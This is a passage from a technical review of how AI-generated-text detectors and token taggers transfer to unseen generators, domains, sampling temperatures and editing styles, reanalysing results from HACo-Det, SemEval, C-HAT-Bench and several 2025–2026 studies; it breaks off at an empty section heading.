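UniTor used ModernBERT-large in both DeSegMa-IT tasks, so its results allow an unusually direct comparison. In the segmentation task, where the training and test sets used the same generators, the model's error on texts held out from the training set was similar to its error on the hidden test set. The document-level task had four generators in the training set and four different ones in the test set. Several versions of the detector were almost perfect on the held-out texts for this task, so the team couldn't tell which version was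 best.

The team submitted a version trained on 14,000 extra texts, hoping that more variety would help with unseen generators. It classified 92.9% of the test documents correctly, but the version without the extra texts later scored 95.8%. Results on the held-out texts had not shown how much accuracy would fall or which version would transfer better.

Matched scores can still help in choosing an encoder. *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* compared six encoders, which ranked in the same order on the development and test sets. RoBERTa-base was last, with errors of 9.04 words on the development set and 31.56 on the test set, and DeBERTa-v3-large was first, with 2.38 and 15.16.

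Development scores were less useful for choosing training data. The DeepPavlov team made extra training texts by cutting out groups of sentences around each switch, which varied the length of the texts and the position of the boundary. This raised DeBERTa-v3-large's development error slightly, from 2.38 words to 2.54, but lowered its test error from 15.16 to 13.38, so choosing by development score would have meant rejecting the better version. The 13.38 also beats TM-TREK's winning score, but it is not a blind result, because the team reached it after the competition while comparing twelve versions on the test set.

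DeSegMa-IT's document-level task measures false alarms on fully human documents, which neither boundary task does because every text in them contains a machine-written part. The document-level winner wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human articles and caught 90% of the machine-written ones. Pangram, which took part without training on the competition's texts, flagged no human articles but caught only 78% of the machine-written ones, so its accuracy was lower than every ranked team's.

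## Controlled experiments with unseen generators

SemEval's scores combine the effects of a new domain and new generators. Controlled experiments can separate the two effects by leaving one generator out of training while keeping the domains, instructions and labelling rule the same.

Researchers have run few controlled experiments that test token taggers on unseen generators. They have tested document-level encoders on more generators, but these encoders only need enough evidence somewhere in a text, so their scores probably overestimate how well a tagger would do.

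### Leaving one generator out of HACo-Det

HACo-Det, the corpus by Su and colleagues, has 2,800 English texts in each of four domains: news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. One of four models (Llama-3-8B, Mixtral, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini) polished several passages in each text, usually of 10 to 15 sentences, and was instructed to make them "more human-like". The labels follow the same-word rule, so words the model kept are labelled human.

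In the ordinary test, a DeBERTa tagger trains on texts from all four models and all four domains. In the transfer tests, it trains on texts from three of the models, or three of the domains, and labels texts from the one left out.

| Left out of training | Machine share of test words | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 69% | 3.9% | 0.831 |
| Llama-3 | 16% | 74% | 4.2% | 0.854 |
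| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 65% | 4.0% | 0.815 |
| Mixtral | 12% | 61% | 3.3% | 0.808 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% | 3.1% | 0.768 |
| Stories | 21% | 71% | 6.0% | 0.830 |
| News | 20% | 71% | 6.5% | 0.826 |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 65% | 3.9% | 0.800 |
| Scientific papers | 12% | 58% | 4.4% | 0.776 |

With a generator not seen in training, the tagger mostly missed more machine-written words. It still marked only 3–4% of human words as machine-written, presumably because the human text was of the same kind as in training. When the training data left out news or stories, it marked 6% or more of the human words.

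If each generator polished about the same amount of text, recall averaged about 65% for both new generators and new domains, only four points below recall on familiar texts. The 65% averages weight each test by its number of machine words.

The differences between generators are much larger. The tagger caught 74% of Llama-3's words without training on any of them, more than it caught in the ordinary test, so Llama-3's edits are probably easier to find. GPT-4o's edits may be hard to find even for a tagger that has trained on them. The ordinary test gives one score for all four generators, so we can't tell from it how much of GPT-4o's low recall is due to the tagger not having trained on that model's edits.

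The drop in macro-F1 for GPT-4o also looks slightly worse than it is, because its test texts contain fewer machine-generated words. If these made up the usual 12% of words, the same error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.785 instead of 0.768.

Su and colleagues describe the set-up inconsistently. According to their methods section, the tagger trains on one generator and is tested on the other three, but according to their table captions, it trains on three and is tested on the one named. The precision of random labels helps to settle this, because it equals the share of test words that are machine-written. If the methods section were right, and each score covered the other three generators, only about 1% of the words in Llama-3's texts would be machine-written, compared with 25% in GPT-4o's. Since the rewritten passages make up about 36% of the corpus, Llama-3 would have replaced one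 word in 25 of them and GPT-4o more than two in three. That is implausible because the labelling rule marks nearly all common words as human.

If the captions are right, Llama-3 replaced about 44% of the words in its passages and GPT-4o about 23%. This conflicts with Su and colleagues' own comparison of the texts, which found that GPT-4o changed the wording most. The lower percentage could also explain the low recall on GPT-4o more simply, because its new words would be scattered more thinly among human ones.

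Su and colleagues also tested SeqXGPT, which trains a small network on token probabilities from other language models. With all four generators in training, it detected only 4.6% of machine-written words, so it had barely learned the task. Its recall of less than 3% for each generator left out of training is therefore weak evidence of a failure to transfer. It worked better on whole sentences, where its recall fell only from 42% to 38–40% when a generator was left out.

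Methods that apply a fixed formula to probabilities raise the same problem. Su and colleagues write that some of these methods generalise best, but their accuracy was already close to chance on familiar texts, so it could hardly fall further.

### Twelve generators in training, others in the test

Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Fine-Grained Detection of AI Generated Texts*, are more optimistic. They built a dataset of 2.45 million texts in 23 languages using 12 generators, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 40% of the texts are for training, and each language has its own tagger, so the English tagger was trained on about 48,000 texts.

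In most of the texts, a model continues a human newspaper article from a random point after the 30th word. The rest are written entirely by a human or entirely by a model. The tagger is a multilingual Longformer with a CRF. It accepts up to 16,384 tokens, so it can process most documents whole.

On new texts from the same sources, the English tagger labelled 96.0% of words correctly. It did worse on articles written entirely by people, marking about 10% of their words as machine-written. This false positive rate averaged 18% across all 23 languages and was 28% for Spanish, which is high for familiar newspaper text.

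Kadiyala and colleagues tested transfer on SemEval's hidden test set, first with a tagger trained on 10,000 texts by a single generator, Aya-23, and then with one trained on all 12 generators.

| Training texts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 only | 86.5% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 15% |
| All 12 generators | 86.0% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 89.6% | 26% |

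Kadiyala and colleagues do not list the false positive rates beside these scores, but they can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall. Those three scores are consistent with each other only if about 66% of the test words are machine-written, and this determines how many human words the tagger got wrong. Adding 11 generators made the tagger label more words as machine-written, so it caught another 5% of the machine words but wrongly marked another 11% of the human ones.

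The F1 of nearly 90% is also less impressive than it seems, because the data contains so much machine text that marking every word as machine-generated would give an F1 of 79%.

The domain and the prompts changed along with the generators, so this test can't isolate the effect of a new generator. The generators were also not equally new in the two runs, since GPT-4o and o1 come from the same company as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

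The other transfer results are document-level. Kadiyala and colleagues took the tagger trained only on Aya-23 and labelled each essay based on how often the tags changed and which label had the longest unbroken run. This method was 99.1% accurate on essays by non-native English speakers. The best entry in the competition that supplied the essays had trained on the same domain and generators and reached 99.3%. In Arabic, the tagger scored 95.9% and the best entry 96.1%.

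A comparison with other detectors on samples from three benchmarks is less favourable. Kadiyala and colleagues report the highest average F1 for their own system, at 0.812, followed by GLTR (a probability-based tool from 2019) at 0.807, RADAR at 0.794 and Binoculars at 0.778. But the individual scores they list average 0.808 for RADAR and 0.810 for Binoculars, so all four detectors perform almost equally well.

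### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Su and colleagues conclude that word-level detection is "far from solved", while Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that their taggers perform well on unseen generators. Part of the difference comes from the share of machine-generated words in the test texts. The table shows what each tagger's F1 for machine-generated words would be at two different shares, calculated from its recall and false positive rate on unseen generators.

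| Tagger and test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 if 12% of words are machine | F1 if 66% of words are machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Llama-3 left out | 74% | 4% | 72% | 84% |
| Su and colleagues, GPT-4o left out | 54% | 3% | 61% | 70% |
| Kadiyala and colleagues, Aya-23 only | 87% | 15% | 58% | 89% |
| Kadiyala and colleagues, 12 generators | 92% | 26% | 48% | 90% |

Both of Kadiyala and colleagues' taggers do better than Su and colleagues' tagger when most of the text is machine-written, but worse when most of it is human-written, because they then wrongly flag more human words than they correctly flag machine words. A teacher or editor who receives mainly human writing would therefore rank the taggers differently from someone who reads the published F1 scores.

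The calculation doesn't make the tasks equally hard. In HACo-Det, the tagger may have to pick out one machine-written word between two human-written ones. In a continuation, every word after the switch is machine-written, so the tagger can draw on dozens or hundreds of neighbouring words with the same label. The CRF also suits texts with a single switch.

Continuations may contain a clue that works for any generator. Kadiyala and colleagues cut many articles mid-sentence, so the model had to finish the sentence before going on. Across all 12 generators, the median length of these endings was 9 to 11 words, while the human endings they replaced had an average median of about 13. A tagger that learned to recognise these shorter endings could find the switch from human to AI text even with an unfamiliar generator. The clue would be useless in HACo-Det, where the model rewrites complete sentences.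 The way a text is made also affected Su and colleagues' tagger, which did poorly on the dataset with a different revision method.

The age of the generators may also contribute. Kadiyala and colleagues tested transfer on models from 2023, while the hardest generator in HACo-Det was GPT-4o, from 2024. On Kadiyala and colleagues' own test set, where every generator had also appeared in training, English accuracy was 91.8% for GPT-4o and 96.6% for o1. GPT-4o text therefore seems difficult to detect even for a tagger trained on it.

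### Seven generators, each tested against the others

Document-level experiments can compare many pairs of generators because each detector needs only two sets of single-author texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) used seven open models: Mistral 123B, Llama 70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Solar 22B and three sizes of Qwen.

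The human texts came from four sources (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews, and answers to questions), with 3,000 from each. Each of seven models wrote a counterpart to every text. Stock phrases such as "Certainly!" were removed, along with headings, bullet points and asterisks, so that detectors couldn't rely on them. A separate detector was then trained on each model's texts and tested on those of all seven, giving 49 accuracies for each source. This was done with two encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and a small DeBERTa-v3.

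Detectors were almost perfect on text from the generator they were trained on. Most also transferred fairly well to the other models, but those trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama. Changing the domain reduced accuracy more. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news from the same generator, where guessing would give 50%.

Xia and colleagues tried to explain these differences with 80 measurements of language, such as the frequency of past-tense verbs. For each measurement, they calculated the gap between human and machine texts in the training data, subtracted the corresponding gap in the test data, and correlated the result with accuracy. The strongest correlation for transfer between generators was 0.416, for past-tense verbs with DeBERTa, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. With RoBERTa, the strongest was 0.385, for the pronoun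 "it".

The calculation also misses accuracy losses that are equal in both directions. Suppose a detector trained on Qwen is 80% accurate on Llama, and a detector trained on Llama is 80% accurate on Qwen. If Qwen's gap in past-tense verbs is two points larger than Llama's, the difference is +2 for one detector and −2 for the other. The two results cancel out, even though both detectors lost accuracy when the gap changed. The correlations can therefore help to explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other, but not why it is poor in both.

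### Successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic

In a University of Waterloo thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) tested how well detectors transfer between older and newer models from the same company. Each detector was a RoBERTa classifier trained on human texts and texts by one model. The texts were scientific articles and stories, plus news for the OpenAI models, and were at most 256 tokens long.

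The tables give recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over ten training runs. For the OpenAI models:

| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

For the Anthropic models:

| Trained on | Tested on Claude 3 Opus | Tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tested on Claude 4 Sonnet |
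|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

In the worst result, a detector that caught 97% of GPT-3.5's texts caught only 22% of o4-mini's, at the same false positive rate and in the same domains. A school that bought such a detector in 2023 and tested it properly would have had no warning of this drop.

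David also found that detectors can fail in this way and still score well on common measures. On scientific texts, Binoculars caught 62% of GPT-3.5's output at a 1% false positive rate but none of the output of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, even though it needs no training on any particular generator and so should in principle work on new ones. Its AUC on the three newer models was still between 80% and 93%. AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can rank most machine texts above most human ones and still be useless at a threshold strict enough that it rarely flags human writing.

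Binoculars did better on stories, where it detected 27–40% of the newer OpenAI models' texts and 62–94% of Claude's. A claim that a detector works on a new generator should therefore include the type of text.

### What generators have in common

The tagger trained only on Aya-23, a model from Cohere, still caught 87% of the words written by models from Meta and OpenAI. Such transfer requires some similarity in how the generators write. One plausible reason for this similarity is that companies train their models on similar text and then use similar methods to make them follow instructions.

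Gromadzki and colleagues offer indirect evidence that texts from different generators resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. Their 99.6% score came from separating human documents from those of 21 models, all of which were represented in the training data. They then trained 20 classifiers, each to recognise one model's texts. Half of the tokens came from each classifier's target model, and the other half from people and all the other models. These classifiers were only 78–92% accurate, probably because much of the text they had to reject came from similar models.

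Gromadzki and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained only the last layer. This suggests that differences between human and machine documents are already easy to detect in a language model's vectors. The same method worked poorly on HACo-Det, but there the tagger had to find individual words that a model had changed.

Gromadzki and colleagues did not train the public DeBERTa detector from the company Desklib, so its results on the same corpus are a rough test of transfer. It caught 96% of the machine documents but, judging by the published scores, also flagged about 22% of the human ones. The corpus contains tweets and short comments, which are hard to classify, so the false alarms may have little to do with the generators.

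It is unclear whether instruction training creates the common features. Kadiyala and colleagues report in one place that instruction-tuned models were harder to detect than their base versions, but in another that models with less instruction training were harder to detect. None of these studies tested the question directly by fine-tuning several base models on the same instructions and measuring whether detectors then transfer better between them.

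### Whether model families help

If models from one company share a style, a detector trained on one of them should work on the others. *FAID* uses this idea in a document-level detector that treats each model family as having its own style, learns to identify the family, and adapts to unfamiliar data without retraining.

The evidence for such family styles is mixed. When Su and colleagues left GPT-4o out of training, it had the lowest recall of the four generators, even though its smaller relative GPT-4o mini stayed in. David's detector trained on GPT-3.5 transferred very well to GPT-4o but very badly to o4-mini, also from the same company. David only tested transfer within each company, so the results can't show whether a detector trained on Claude would have done worse on o4-mini.

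Xia and colleagues found that Qwen and Solar, from different companies, had similar profiles on the study's language measurements. They single out only Llama as a problem for the detectors trained on Qwen and Solar, even though their DeepSeek model is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model. This suggests that later training can change a model's style considerably, because if the underlying model determined the style, the DeepSeek model should have been about as hard for those detectors as Llama.

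Gromadzki and colleagues compared single models with families more directly by training the same language model to recognise first only its own texts and then texts from its whole family.

| Language model used as classifier | Accuracy on its own texts | Accuracy on its family's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 92% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 89% | 83% |
| Falcon3-7B | 82% | 81% |
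| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | 81% |

If the models in a family share a strong style, the family should be easier to recognise than a single member, because the classifier no longer has to distinguish between similar models. That happened only with Llama. The sets of texts differed in size and content, so small differences in the results mean little, but the other four families showed no sign of a strong shared style.

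Combining the specialised classifiers produced many false positives. Gromadzki and colleagues called a document machine-written if any of 21 single-model classifiers gave it an average score of at least 0.5. This caught 98.8% of machine documents but wrongly flagged about 61% of human ones. If the classifiers erred independently, a false positive rate of 4.4% each would produce that result. Using six classifiers instead, five for model families and one for an OpenAI model, reduced the rate to about 38%. The failure therefore comes largely from the rule for combining the classifiers, and is weak evidence about how similar the generators are.

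### Whether more generators in training help

In the only direct comparison with a token tagger, going from one training generator to 12 left F1 on SemEval's texts almost unchanged. This is surprising because training on many generators should make a detector less reliant on patterns specific to one model, and the tagger trained on 12 generators also had several times as many training texts.

On RAID, a document-level benchmark with 11 generators, Kadiyala and colleagues raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.79 by training the tagger on all 12 of their generators instead of Aya-23 alone. They flagged a document if the tagger marked at least 1% of its tokens, so a tagger that marks more tokens overall will flag more documents, both machine-written and human-written. The SemEval results suggest that the tagger trained on 12 generators did mark more tokens, and F1 alone can't show how much of the gain came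 from that.

David trained larger DeBERTa detectors on text from all four OpenAI models, all four Anthropic models, or all eight. The training data included every test generator, so these results show how covering more generators affects detection but don't measure transfer to new ones. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the OpenAI detector caught 73% of GPT-4o's texts on average, while the detector trained on all eight models caught only 38%. David concludes that the extra variety introduced conflicting signals.

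The individual training runs make that conclusion doubtful. Each detector was trained only three times, so one unusual run could change its average a great deal. On GPT-4o, the three runs caught 58%, 66% and 95% for the OpenAI detector and 8%, 16% and 90% for the combined one. When David instead fixed recall at 90%, the combined detector no longer did worse on the four OpenAI models. Its average false positive rate was 0.57%, compared with 0.64% for the OpenAI detector. On the Anthropic models, the combined detector was slightly worse than the specialised one, at 0.56% compared with 0.43%.

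To settle whether training on more generators improves detection of unseen ones, researchers would need to keep the number of training texts fixed, vary the number of generators that produced them, and test every detector on the same unseen generators. They would also need to hold the false positive rate constant, because a detector can otherwise appear to improve just by flagging more text.

### Whether newer generators are harder

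David describes a trend in which transfer weakens as models get further apart in time, and detectors trained on newer models usually work better on older ones than the reverse. The OpenAI results fit this pattern. Averaged over all pairs, recall was 63% when the test model was newer than the training model and 77% when it was older. The true difference may be larger, because the detectors for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had about a fifth as many training texts as the others.

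The Anthropic results do not fit this trend, as recall averaged 72% on newer models and 68% on older ones. Most of the losses involve Claude 3 Opus, which is both the oldest of the four models and the only one from Anthropic's larger Opus line. Among the three Sonnet models, recall was between 79% and 92% in every direction of transfer, even though their releases span almost a year. A difference between Opus and Sonnet would explain these results as well as age does.

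GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are an even clearer case, because OpenAI released both in April 2025. A detector trained on o4-mini caught 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, but one trained on GPT-4.1 caught only 75% of o4-mini's. The release date can't explain this difference. The reason may be that o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, but David's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

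New models are also not necessarily hard to detect once a detector has trained on them. David's RoBERTa detectors caught 98% of o4-mini's texts and 96% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, compared with 85% of Claude 3 Opus's. Detectors therefore struggle with new generators at least partly because they lack training examples, which a developer can add after the model's release. Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, is the newest generator in any of these experiments.

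## Controlled experiments with changed domains, sampling settings and editing patterns

A detector can become less accurate when there is a change in the generator, the subject matter, the sampling settings or the way a person and a model share the writing. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues published tests of a token tagger that cover all four changes.

### A tagger trained on Yelp reviews

Lu and colleagues trained a DeBERTa tagger on Yelp reviews divided into two-sentence blocks. A human wrote the first sentence of each block, and GPT-5-nano wrote the second in about half of the blocks. They tested the tagger on stories, news articles and essays in which one of three newer models had written part of each four-sentence block. The table gives the AUC for this tagger and for their own smoothing method.

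| Generator | Tagger: stories | Tagger: news | Tagger: essays | Smoothing: stories | Smoothing: news | Smoothing: essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.882 | 0.855 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.757 | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.842 |

Each figure is a median over documents.

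The tagger's results depend more on the generator than on the type of text. Its average score is 0.82 for Gemini and 0.76 for Claude, but between 0.79 and 0.80 for each of the three types of text. All three types were new to the tagger, though, and Lu and colleagues give no score for new Yelp reviews by GPT-5-nano, so the table can't show how much accuracy the tagger lost going from reviews to stories.

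On CoAuthor, the recorded writing sessions with GPT-3, the tagger's AUC was 0.491, no better than guessing. A change of genre probably doesn't explain this, because CoAuthor consists of stories and argumentative essays, and the tagger's AUC was 0.74 to 0.83 on constructed stories and essays. Two other differences are more likely causes. GPT-3 is much older than GPT-5-nano and may write quite differently. Authorship in CoAuthor can also change in the middle of a sentence, which never happened in the training texts. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

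### Smoothing without labelled tokens

Lu and colleagues' own method reached 0.765 on CoAuthor, the best of the seven methods they compared. It smooths the token scores of AdaDetectGPT, a document-level detector based on token probabilities. The method needs no token-level labels, but it still depends on training because AdaDetectGPT learned its scoring function from human and machine texts.

The other results on CoAuthor suggest that the tagger failed because of what it had learned from the words. SegFormer, which labels sentences and was also trained on the Yelp texts, scored 0.521. SenPred was trained on the same texts but received only the mean and standard deviation of each sentence's token scores, and scored 0.685. GPT-3's writing in CoAuthor was therefore still detectable, though not by the cues that DeBERTa had learned from GPT-5-nano's reviews.

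Since Lu and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, their choices may favour the method. They trained the tagger on one domain and one generator, and a more varied training set could have helped it considerably. The method's lead also depends on how authorship alternates. When they placed the authorship switches at random between sentences, the tagger's average AUC rose slightly, from 0.796 to 0.812, while their own method's fell from 0.858 to 0.824. Its lead shrank from 0.062 to 0.012, perhaps because random switches create many short passages, which smoothing tends to blur.

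AUC also does not assess the decision about which tokens to mark. The method makes this decision by splitting a document's smoothed scores into a high and a low group, with the cut placed so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible. It then marks the high group as machine-written. Applied literally, this rule would mark part of every document, even a human-written one whose scores all lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The tool's public version marked nothing in a human-written abstract, so it presumably includes another check.

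### From one corpus to another

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained document-level detectors on one collection of answers to questions and tested them on another. The collections were HC3, which pairs human answers with answers by ChatGPT, and ELI5, which pairs answers from a Reddit forum with answers by Mistral-7B. In both, they matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20% so that detectors couldn't rely on length.

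They report that every family of detectors lost 5 to 30 points of AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100, on the unfamiliar corpus, but their detailed results show a wider range. The five encoders lost 2.5 to 11.5 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and used measurements such as sentence length and punctuation, lost 33 points in one direction.

High scores on familiar texts did not predict which detectors would transfer. RoBERTa and a small convolutional network that classifies text using short runs of two to five tokens both had an AUC above 0.999 on HC3. On ELI5, RoBERTa's AUC fell to 0.974 and the convolutional network's fell to 0.830.

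These losses are hard to attribute to the domain because the generator changes along with the corpus. The corpora also overlap in subject matter, since 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Baidya and colleagues also limited Mistral's answers to 150 tokens, so many presumably stop mid-sentence, which a detector trained on ELI5 could use as a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues changed the domain more cleanly in C-HAT-Bench, their Chinese-language benchmark, because the same six generators produced the machine text in all five domains. They trained a Chinese RoBERTa detector on one domain at a time:

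- Trained on news, it was 86–89% accurate on each of the other four domains.
- Trained on answers to questions, it averaged 80% on the others, but only 62% on legal documents.
- Literature was the hardest domain to transfer to, with an average of 78%. As training material it worked well, giving an average of 85% on the other domains.

The accuracy lost in a new domain therefore depends on both domains and on the direction of transfer, so a single figure would be misleading. These accuracies are also optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each combination using the correct labels of the test texts, which nobody has when a detector is in use.

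### A good AUC with a bad threshold

AUC measures only whether machine texts score higher than human ones. If every score rises in a new domain, the order may stay almost the same while the threshold ends up in the wrong place. The following scores are invented:

| | Five human texts | Five machine texts | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
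| New domain | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.96 | 50% |

In the new domain, the machine text scores higher than the human text in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. But all five human texts score above 0.5, so the detector wrongly flags them all. A threshold of 0.94 would catch all the machine texts and wrongly flag one human text, for an accuracy of 90%.

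Baidya and colleagues' encoders show the same problem when trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5:

| Encoder | AUC on HC3 | AUC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 | Average score of human texts | Average score of machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 79.7% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 84.9% | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 88.4% | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 84.0% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
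| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 57.3% | 0.85 | 1.00 |

RoBERTa has the best AUC on ELI5 but the second-worst accuracy. It catches nearly all the machine texts, and half of the test texts are human, so an accuracy of 79.7% means it wrongly flags about 41% of human texts. By the same calculation, DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flags about 85%. On HC3, the rates were about 6% for RoBERTa and 22% for DeBERTa-v3.

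The best threshold can also shift in the other direction, so a single correction would not work for all detectors. The small convolutional network trained on HC3 gave human texts in ELI5 an average score of only 0.12, but it gave machine texts just 0.53 and so missed many of them.

Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa-v3's failure to overfitting to HC3's formal style. This is doubtful, since 69% of HC3's human answers come from Reddit. Human answers in HC3 had an average score of 0.22, so the Reddit answers could have averaged at most about 0.32, even if all the others scored zero. Human answers from the same forum averaged 0.85 in ELI5. Differences in how the two datasets were prepared, such as spacing or line breaks, could explain this gap better than style. DeBERTa-v3 was also only 78% accurate when trained and tested on ELI5, so it was unreliable even without a change of corpus.

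A drifting threshold is fairly easy to correct, because setting a false positive rate takes only human texts from the new domain, such as essays written before ChatGPT. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it can't move a score across 0.5.

When a token tagger's threshold drifts, the tagger marks more words as AI-generated in every human document. Su and colleagues' tagger, for example, wrongly marked more human words when they left news out of training. Lu and colleagues compute AUC within each document, so their figures can't show this kind of failure. Raising every token's score in a news article by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged.

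### How sampling settings leave a trace

A generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how it picks one. Temperature T replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a model has four candidates for the last word of "The lake was":

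| | calm | quiet | still | luminous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 83% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% |

With a top-p of 0.9, the model can never write "luminous" here, but a person might. One word choice is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over a text. Suppose that at every position, a person picks one of the discarded words 5% of the time and the model never does. The model is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as the person to pick a word from the permitted set. Over 20 such words the ratio is 2.8, and over 200 it is about 28,000.

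The calculation exaggerates the evidence by treating the choices as independent, but it shows why this trace is much more useful for whole documents than for short passages. It also shows that ruling out a person takes many ordinary words, while one discarded word is enough to rule out a model with these settings.

An encoder can learn that machine texts contain few surprising words without calculating each word's probability. That cue fails if the generator later samples from its full range of words. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, an early document-level study. They trained BERT on GPT-2 texts produced with one sampling method and tested it on texts produced with another. A classifier trained on top-k text did poorly on text sampled without a cut-off. They also found that cutting off unlikely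 words made machine texts easier for the classifier to recognise but harder for people, because it removed obvious mistakes.

For current models, the evidence on token taggers is limited to Lu and colleagues' test of temperature. They had Grok 4.1 Fast write its share of the texts at three temperatures, and tested the tagger trained on Yelp reviews:

| Temperature | Stories | News | Essays | Average AUC |
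|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| 0.6 | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.840 |
| 0.9 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.836 |

The average barely changes, and the largest difference for any type of text is 0.035. This may be because temperature has little effect when one word is much more probable than the others. If the model gives one word a probability of 95% and another 5%, it picks the first about 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.9 and almost always at 0.3. If Grok's probabilities are this uneven for most words, the three sets of texts would be very similar.

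With Grok's default settings, the tagger's average AUC on the same types of text was 0.805, which is lower than at any of the three temperatures. Either the default settings produce text that is harder to detect or results vary by about 0.03 from one set of texts to another. If results vary that much, the test couldn't detect a small effect of temperature. Lu and colleagues also left top-p unchanged, so they didn't test the kind of cut-off that caused problems for detectors of GPT-2 text.

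### Continuations, filled gaps and rewrites

C-HAT-Bench lets researchers compare different ways of involving a model in the same human text. It has 5,000 human texts and about 240,000 machine-involved versions of them, written by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four Chinese models. Yang and colleagues ran 17 existing document-level detectors on these texts. The table gives the AUC for three of the stronger ones.

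| How the model was involved | SpecDetect | BLOOMZ-3B | ReMoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a text from its topic | 0.906 | 0.998 | 0.879 |
| Continued the first 30 tokens | 0.895 | 0.979 | 0.833 |
| Replaced the last 15–35% | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.706 |
| Replaced 15–35% in scattered passages | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Polished the whole text lightly | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.730 |
| Rewrote the whole text thoroughly | 0.773 | 0.634 | 0.800 |

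BLOOMZ-3B, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, was almost perfect when the generator had written nearly all of the text, but it did worst of the three detectors on rewritten text. Performance fell less for SpecDetect, which measures how token probabilities fluctuate over a text, and for ReMoDetect, which is built on DeBERTa. Thorough rewriting barely affected ReMoDetect, possibly because its training data included partly rewritten texts, but the three detectors differ in many other ways.

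Averaged over all 17 detectors, AUC was 12% lower on the other kinds of text than on continuations. Yang and colleagues also highlight the largest drop, 44.4%, which was RADAR's fall from 0.540 to 0.300. RADAR was already close to guessing at 0.540, so this figure isn't a good measure of how editing affects a working detector.

They then trained two detectors on one kind of machine involvement at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was uneven. The Chinese RoBERTa detector transferred well from filled gaps to continuations and to texts written from prompts, but poorly in reverse. A plausible reason is that training on machine text mixed with human text forces a detector to learn weaker cues, which are also present when the model writes the whole text.

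A third comparison, between generators, gave no general rule about which one to train on. Texts by GPT-5.5 were the best training data for the RoBERTa detector but the worst for the other detector, ImBD. As in the domain comparison, Yang and colleagues chose every threshold using the test labels.

### Why one tagger missed almost every boundary

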